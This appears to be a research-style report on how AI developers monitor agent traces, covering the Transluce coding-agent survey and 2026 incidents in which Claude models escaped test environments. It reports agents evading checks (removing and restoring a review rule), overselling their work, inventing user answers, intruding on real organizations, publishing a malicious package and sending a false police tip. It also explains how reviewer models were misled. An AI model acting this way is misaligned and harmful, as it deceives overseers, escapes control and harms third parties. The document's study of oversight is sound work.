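By August, the reviewers were flagging roughly 100,000 traces a week. If the filters still discarded 95% of flags, as they did in April, about 5,000 would have remained, or 100 for every trace that a person read. The summarizing software would then have done most of the selection. Its misses are harder to measure than a reviewer's because it ranks traces against one another, so whether a harmful trace makes the list can depend on the other traces that day.

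The second stage passed on four of the five planted test cases but neither of the two accidental mass deletions, though Anthropic would have liked to see both. With so few planted cases, the true share of such cases that it passes on could be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%. The planted cases are also weak evidence of how well it catches ordinary damage, which seems to be much more common than sabotage.

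The system surfaced several of the most dangerous actions that Claude Mythos Preview took inside the company, and several cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to insert bugs into code only after several sessions that shared a memory file. Anthropic's monitoring detected the problem, which its pre-release audit missed. The researchers had not trained the model to hide its actions, so a model that hid them might have evaded both.

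An investigation can start from a flag, from an error that Anthropic staff find when checking an agent's work, or from a customer complaint made through the product, by email or on social media. Staff report anything strange on the company's chat system and decide how much effort it deserves. The response can include reversing the action and looking for similar ones. Anthropic has not tested how well these investigations work, and expects them to be less reliable when the evidence is ambiguous.

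Anthropic calls after-the-fact review "an unsuitable mitigation" for irreversible actions and relies on blocking instead. But in April, it had not evaluated the sandboxes and blocking classifiers for its most autonomous agents against the risks in its own assessment, and it thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of them. It had measured its after-the-fact review in much more detail than these live checks.

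### What outsiders can check

GovAI concluded that the published information was not enough for outsiders to judge how well either company's review works, and it made five recommendations. The table compares these recommendations with what OpenAI disclosed in March and Anthropic in April.

| GovAI's recommendation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Report the share of outputs monitored, by type of use | More than 99.9% of traffic in standard coding deployments | Sampling rates by type of traffic, but not how much traffic each type makes up |
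| Report the share of planted attacks that reach human review | No figure | 4 of 5, for one of its two reviewers |
| Report the share of those that people then escalate | No figure | No figure |
| Report the time from an attack to its detection | Only the time from the end of a session to its review | No figure |
| Make planted attacks resemble real ones | A sabotage test that OpenAI considered easier than real use | Mostly benchmarks and invented transcripts, with a few real cases and attacks by a METR tester |

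Neither company had fully met any of the five. OpenAI has since moved towards the last one. Its October post covers tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits of current traffic. In September it published six reports, under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models over the previous six months. Other developers can use such reports to look for the same behaviour, but not to work out what share of cases the company finds.

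Companies have a reason to withhold some of this, because knowing exactly what a company reads would help an attacker, and perhaps a future model, avoid review. The risk comes mainly from publishing coverage by type of use. Publishing the share of planted attacks that people escalate, or the typical time to detection, would reveal much less about which activity goes unread.

As far as GovAI knew, no other developer had published anything about its offline review. Google and Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, did share private information about their monitoring for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it very hard to stop. Monitoring and security at the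 time were therefore not enough to rule one out.

Any company could have left METR's exercise without public notice, and each could redact or anonymize its own information. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. The public can't compare Google's or Meta's review with the two described here. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta has disclosed incidents in which its models accessed real organizations during evaluations, but those disclosures don't show how much of its agents' activity anyone reads.

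### A survey of 8,600 coding sessions

Researchers outside the large developers can study traces that users have made public. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organization Transluce, is the largest such study described here. It covers about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff.

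The study counted two kinds of misbehaviour. In "overselling", the agent gives the user a better impression of its work than the trace supports. In "monitor evasion", the agent weakens or skips a check on its work without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production.

| Sessions | Behaviour | Sessions judged | Any case | Severe cases |
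|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce staff | Overselling | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Transluce staff | Monitor evasion | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

In one severe case, a project's settings required an approving review before anyone could merge code into the main version. The agent told the user that it was merging, removed the requirement, merged its own code and put the requirement back. The code then went live automatically. Someone who checked the settings the next day would have found the requirement in place, but the trace showed that the agent had removed it, merged the code and then restored it.

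In another case, an agent had instructions to interview the user and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken and returned an empty answer sixteen times. Each time, the agent made up a choice and saved it as the user's decision. The user discovered this only after asking where the answers had come from.

Most cases were far milder. The 14.7% includes any unauthorized bypass, even if the agent disclosed it, the check was faulty or the change was trivial, so it does not measure how often agents do damage. For example, an agent that habitually skips automatic checks when saving code would count, although a person might still review the code before it goes live.

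### How far to trust the rates

Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions using detailed written rules for each behaviour. People had tried these rules on 100 random sessions, checked the cases marked severe, compared the results with a small set they had labelled by hand, and then rewritten parts of them. GPT-5.6 Sol then rechecked each severe case by making the best argument that the agent had done nothing wrong. People looked at the disagreements and revised the rules again.

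This procedure removes false alarms from the severe cases, but it does much less to find severe cases that the judge missed. The researchers intended this, and also told the judge to answer no if it had any doubt that a case was severe. They don't report how often people and the judge agreed, so nobody can correct the rates properly. If the judge recognized 70% of severe evasion and wrongly marked 0.1% of other sessions, correcting a measured rate of 1.9% for these mistakes would give a true rate of 2.6%. If it wrongly marked 1% of other sessions instead, the true rate would be 1.3%.

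One user accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's sessions had explicit rules about code review. Without those 41 cases, the rate would be a little over 1%. Many other sessions had no review or checks, so the agent had nothing to evade. An agent may therefore appear to behave worse for a user who adds strict rules, because there are more rules to break.

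That could also explain part of the difference between SWE-chat and Transluce's own sessions, as could differences in tasks, models and users. The study can't separate these causes, so Transluce warns against using it to rank models. Nearly four fifths of the SWE-chat sessions judged for monitor evasion used Claude Opus 4.6, so the rates mainly describe one model, which newer ones have since replaced.

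The traces are more informative about why agents evade checks. Agents often reasoned that skipping a check was pragmatic because the change was small. Others blamed failing tests on problems that predated their work but seldom verified this. Written project rules did not reliably prevent evasion. In one session, an agent was supposed to coordinate others rather than write code itself. When an automatic check blocked it from writing code, the agent deleted the check's trigger. Operators can act on these patterns without knowing exactly how often they occur, for example by preventing agents from changing the settings that control review.

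Omissions were harder to catch than actions, because the judge had to search the entire trace to show, for example, that an agent never started a required review. Transluce decided not to measure laziness, partly for this reason. Severity, such as whether a skipped test mattered, was also hard to judge without the rest of the code. Some users seemed content with the bypass and just asked for more changes.

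### Why published rates differ so much

Transluce found severe monitor evasion in about 1 in 50 public sessions. OpenAI's reviewer raised a moderate alert in at most about 1 in 20,000 traces. Using its own pipeline, Anthropic found dishonesty about misbehaviour, or attempts to make it harder to notice, in fewer than 1 in 500,000 of Mythos Preview's outputs.

The figures count different things, in units that range from a single output to a whole session, and each reviewer uses a different threshold. Differences between the agents can hardly explain gaps this large. Such rates are most useful when one operator applies the same rules to similar traffic month after month. A rise from 2% to 4% would then be worth investigating, even if the true figures were 3% and 6%. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) gives a similar role to monitoring during training and internal use, alongside fixed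 tests and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

Counts of zero need more careful interpretation. If OpenAI's reviewer had perfect recall, finding no top-level case in 20 million traces would put the true rate below about one in 7 million. But that bound depends on the reviewer recognizing such a case, and it had not encountered a real one before March. If it consistently missed a certain kind of scheming, the count would stay at zero no matter how many traces it reviewed.

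The only direct way to learn about such misses is to read traces that no model has flagged. Anthropic's researchers did some of this for their training monitors and automated tests. They spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose at random, by keyword search, or by other methods that ignored the models' scores. They did not see many important misses. This is reassuring about common failures, but less so about rare ones. Even if a random sample of 300 transcripts contained no missed harms, 1% of all transcripts could still contain one.

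## The large retrospective searches of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic searched its old traces for one kind of failure and found serious cases that its regular review had missed. On 21 July OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then accessed the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude had done anything similar.

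### From 141,006 runs to 481 million traces

Anthropic began its search on 23 July with its cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a piece of secret text called the flag. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The company saw warning signs on the first day and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had found three intrusions into real organizations.

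| When | What Anthropic searched | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| 23–24 July | 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations | Three intrusions, in six runs |
| August | Traces that the July search had overlooked | A fourth intrusion, in one run from January |
| Between then and 9 September | About 481 million traces of many kinds | The same four intrusions |
| By 9 October | Evaluations with deliberate internet access, and less serious behaviour | Four kinds of lesser misconduct |

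All four intrusions happened in exercises built by the same outside company, Irregular. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

The earliest of the three intrusions found in July dated from April, so its trace had been available for about three months, and finding it took a day once somebody looked. Anthropic notified the three organizations on 27 July, and neither of the two it could reach had noticed anything. Waiting for complaints would not have revealed the intrusions, even though Claude had accessed a database containing several hundred rows of one company's data.

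Anthropic acknowledged in August that its security work had overlooked evaluations. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of traces afterwards. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, so a small random sample would almost certainly contain none of them.

However, software could check every run for this failure instead of a sample, because an exercise that is supposed to be offline should never receive a reply from a public internet address. Anthropic concluded that testing the connections beforehand or watching the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

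### The intrusion that the first search missed

In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to search the traces so that it could publish quickly. The search missed a set of traces from runs that also had internet access, because they were not selected for reading. Anthropic discovered them in August while gathering files for METR's planned independent investigation of the incidents. One of them contained the fourth intrusion.

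The fourth intrusion followed a fault that looked harmless. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target machine the same network address as another machine, which made the exercise impossible. The model tried to quit eight times, but the quit command didn't work. It then got into an outside organization's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. A rule that flagged failed attempts to quit could have alerted someone before the attack.

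A working way to quit the task might have prevented another of the intrusions, in which an internal research model turned to real systems after its target machine shut down. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it discovered the shutdown and let it stop without penalty, it abandoned the task within four turns every time.

After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million traces, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and selected 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the selected traces, which would have taken people more than 600,000 hours at four minutes each.

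The search found all four known intrusions again and no others as serious. This is some evidence of good recall, but a search that caught only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time. The search's designers also knew about the four cases, which may have made those cases easier to find than unknown ones. Because the first scan looked for internet access, it could have missed an agent that did damage entirely within Anthropic's own systems.

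### Whether a later review could have prevented the damage

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 read in the exercise's documents that a fictional company's staff would install a software package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Claude decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company to install it.

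Claude needed an email address to open a PyPI account. It looked for a phone number to register one and tried to get money to pay for it, but eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that install new packages to test them. One firm's system leaked its login credentials, and Claude used them to get into the firm's database.

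A review after the run ended could not have prevented this. Claude took more than 400 actions after publishing the package. The runs in the four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so PyPI had probably removed the package well before this run finished.

A reviewer that followed the run as it happened would have had much more time. Claude settled on its plan within the first 70 actions and published the package around action 1,400. If the actions were evenly spaced, that left between 7 and 24 hours to prevent the publication. A reviewer that read the run every half hour would have had at least a dozen chances to intervene.

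In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 left a reviewer much less time to intervene. After about 1,800 actions against its proper target, it found a real company with nearly the same name. It deleted a user's account there about 95 actions later, which took 30 to 90 minutes by the same estimate, so a reviewer that read the log every half hour might have been too late.

### Replaying the intrusions

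Reading a run sooner helps only if the reviewer recognizes the danger, so Anthropic tested several of its safeguards on the traces of the three July incidents. One was its after-the-fact review, which used Claude Opus 4.8 as the reviewer model, followed by a second filter. The others were live checks, including the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
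|---|---|---|---|
| After-the-fact review, with the agent's reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Caught the incident |
| After-the-fact review, without the reasoning | Flagged about 50% of actions | No figure | Flagged nothing |
| Auto mode's live classifier | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% | Blocked 7% |
| New live check for escapes and internet access | Caught it | Caught it | Caught it |

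Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the reviewer model to classify the agent's actions as allowed. Flagging 1% of the run's nearly 1,900 actions would still produce about 19 flags. But Anthropic's April reviewer also flagged about 1% of ordinary traffic, so that many flags on such a long run would hardly have stood out. Anthropic concluded that the review would probably have missed the incident.

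Removing the reasoning fixed the problem for Mythos 5 but would have made the reviewer miss the internal research model. The reviewer caught that model only because its reasoning described the harm it had done. The model's commands and their results raised no flags, perhaps because they didn't clearly show that anyone was harmed.

An operator could have the reviewer read each trace twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and follow up a flag from either reading. That would have caught all three incidents. It would also roughly double the cost and add false alarms, which could be a serious problem in hacking exercises, where even permitted commands look like attacks. Anthropic gives no false positive rate for reviews without the reasoning, so it's hard to judge whether two readings would be practical.

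The live checks also varied. Auto mode's classifier blocked very little of the internal research model's attack, possibly because it was instructed not to interfere with legitimate hacking exercises. When the classifier blocked Mythos 5, the model often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Anthropic's filters against criminal hacking would have stopped all three runs, but mainly because they block hacking exercises in general. They reacted to the opening instructions, before Claude had done anything wrong, so they would be useless for supervising such exercises.

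The new live check, which Anthropic built after the incidents, has an easier job. It looks for an agent that is aggressively probing its test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. An internet connection exists whether or not the agent thinks it is simulated. But Anthropic designed the check with these incidents in mind, so catching them again is weak evidence that it would catch a different kind of failure.

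Anthropic plans to make its after-the-fact review harder to mislead. Meanwhile, it has added another reviewer for internal use, with instructions aimed at incidents like these.

### How Anthropic changed its reading of the traces

People can also give an agent's reasoning too much weight. In its July report, Anthropic called the intrusions closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had false information about their surroundings and arguably had reason to believe that the systems they attacked were part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped after recognizing that its target was real.

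Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It said its first account had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about their beliefs. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless about possible harm.

One experiment tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize the real internet. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its tool calls one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only about 1% as real. Mythos 5 could evidently recognize the signs of a real system, but explained them away or ignored them while pursuing its plan.

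Anthropic also edited the trace to make the internet look more real, then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the plan. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went outside its permitted area in about 45% of reruns with or without the edits. A flat statement that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route.

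The internal research model's decision to stop after recognizing the real company also looked less encouraging after further testing. When Anthropic reran the model from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so the original decision may have been luck.

Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but acted as though it had permission. It answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorized, but when asked who had authorized it, it always answered that nobody had. A reviewer who looked only for confusion about what was real would have missed this error.

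These experiments were limited because another Claude model had to simulate the tool results in the longer reruns, and because the wording of questions affected the answers. Still, they show that a developer that has a complete trace and still has the model can change one piece of evidence and see whether the agent acts differently, which is impossible with a pilot or a bank employee.

### The lesser cases and the false police tip

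The 481-million-trace search found no other case as serious as the four intrusions, but Anthropic then looked for less serious ones. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups what it found into four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting software flaws to run commands on someone else's server
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
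- getting around a fee or access token to reach data
- using web-address shorteners to evade limits on a tool for fetching pages

Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the intrusions. Some involved US government websites, so the company briefed the White House and notified each agency.

박정환's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, describes how Mythos 5 found an access token in the settings file of a local government's map site and used it to request data directly. Anthropic first noticed internally the use of URL shorteners, which the operator of one such service also reported. The search of evaluation traces that began in July uncovered most of the cases. In most cases, Claude could not finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

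The false police tip shows how slow such a search can be. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One Philadelphia police page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention forms.

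The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. Without the website's spam filter, detectives could have received the tip in July and spent weeks on it before Anthropic's warning arrived.

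A simple rule could hold any form addressed to the police, a court or a hospital until a person or a reviewer model had checked it. Anthropic went further and has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. This makes the tests somewhat less realistic, because a model can't be tested properly on finding obscure information online without internet access.

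### What outsiders found and what they could check

Some of the year's evidence came from outside testers. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had overstepped in the institute's hacking tests, for which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations. A reviewer who read ten of the 43 runs at random would have had a 93% chance of seeing at least one of the nine.

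Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI had an incident during testing at Irregular that closely resembled Anthropic's. When an outside tester's setup contributes to a failure, other developers who use the same tester have good reason to search their own traces.

Members of the US Congress asked Anthropic for more information on 10 August. Representative Greg Casar (2026) called its reply insufficient in a letter of 2 September. Anthropic had not released the logs he wanted, or said which period and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered. He also asked whether Anthropic could affirm that there had been only three incidents, and a week later it disclosed a fourth.

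Casar argued that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the intrusions. He asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and who was responsible for reading them. He also pointed out that in late May, before OpenAI's own incident, a team there saw its models communicating without authorization, but nobody escalated it. Target also saw warning signs in 2013 but did not stop its data breach.

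Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 trace with light redactions, so outsiders can check its account of the most serious case. It has not published the traces of the other six runs, partly to protect the organizations that Claude attacked.

METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it wider access. The agreement, which initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers traces from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. This matters because an investigator who receives only the traces a company has already identified can't tell what the company's search missed.

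METR had less freedom when it investigated the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research. OpenAI limited the investigation to activity between 7 and 13 July, although some of it had begun earlier. OpenAI initially planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice to examine more data. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers.

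The investigators also had to rely heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to read the traces, using tokens worth about $400,000 at public prices. One of those models had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, and the reviewer model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another reviewer to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR found no specific evidence that either reviewer had deliberately played down the deception, but a reviewer from a different developer would have provided a useful comparison.

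In October, METR proposed surveying companies' internal traces. A survey could show how common misconduct is without an incident to prompt an investigation. If severe evasion of checks were as common as in the public coding sessions that Transluce studied, about 1 in 50, a random sample of 3,000 traces would contain about 60 cases. But if intrusions were as rare as the six in 141,006 runs, the same sample would have only a 12% chance of including one, and finding them would still require a targeted search of all the traces. For either method, outsiders would need to check that the company's list of traces was complete, since Anthropic missed the January intrusion because its selection was incomplete.
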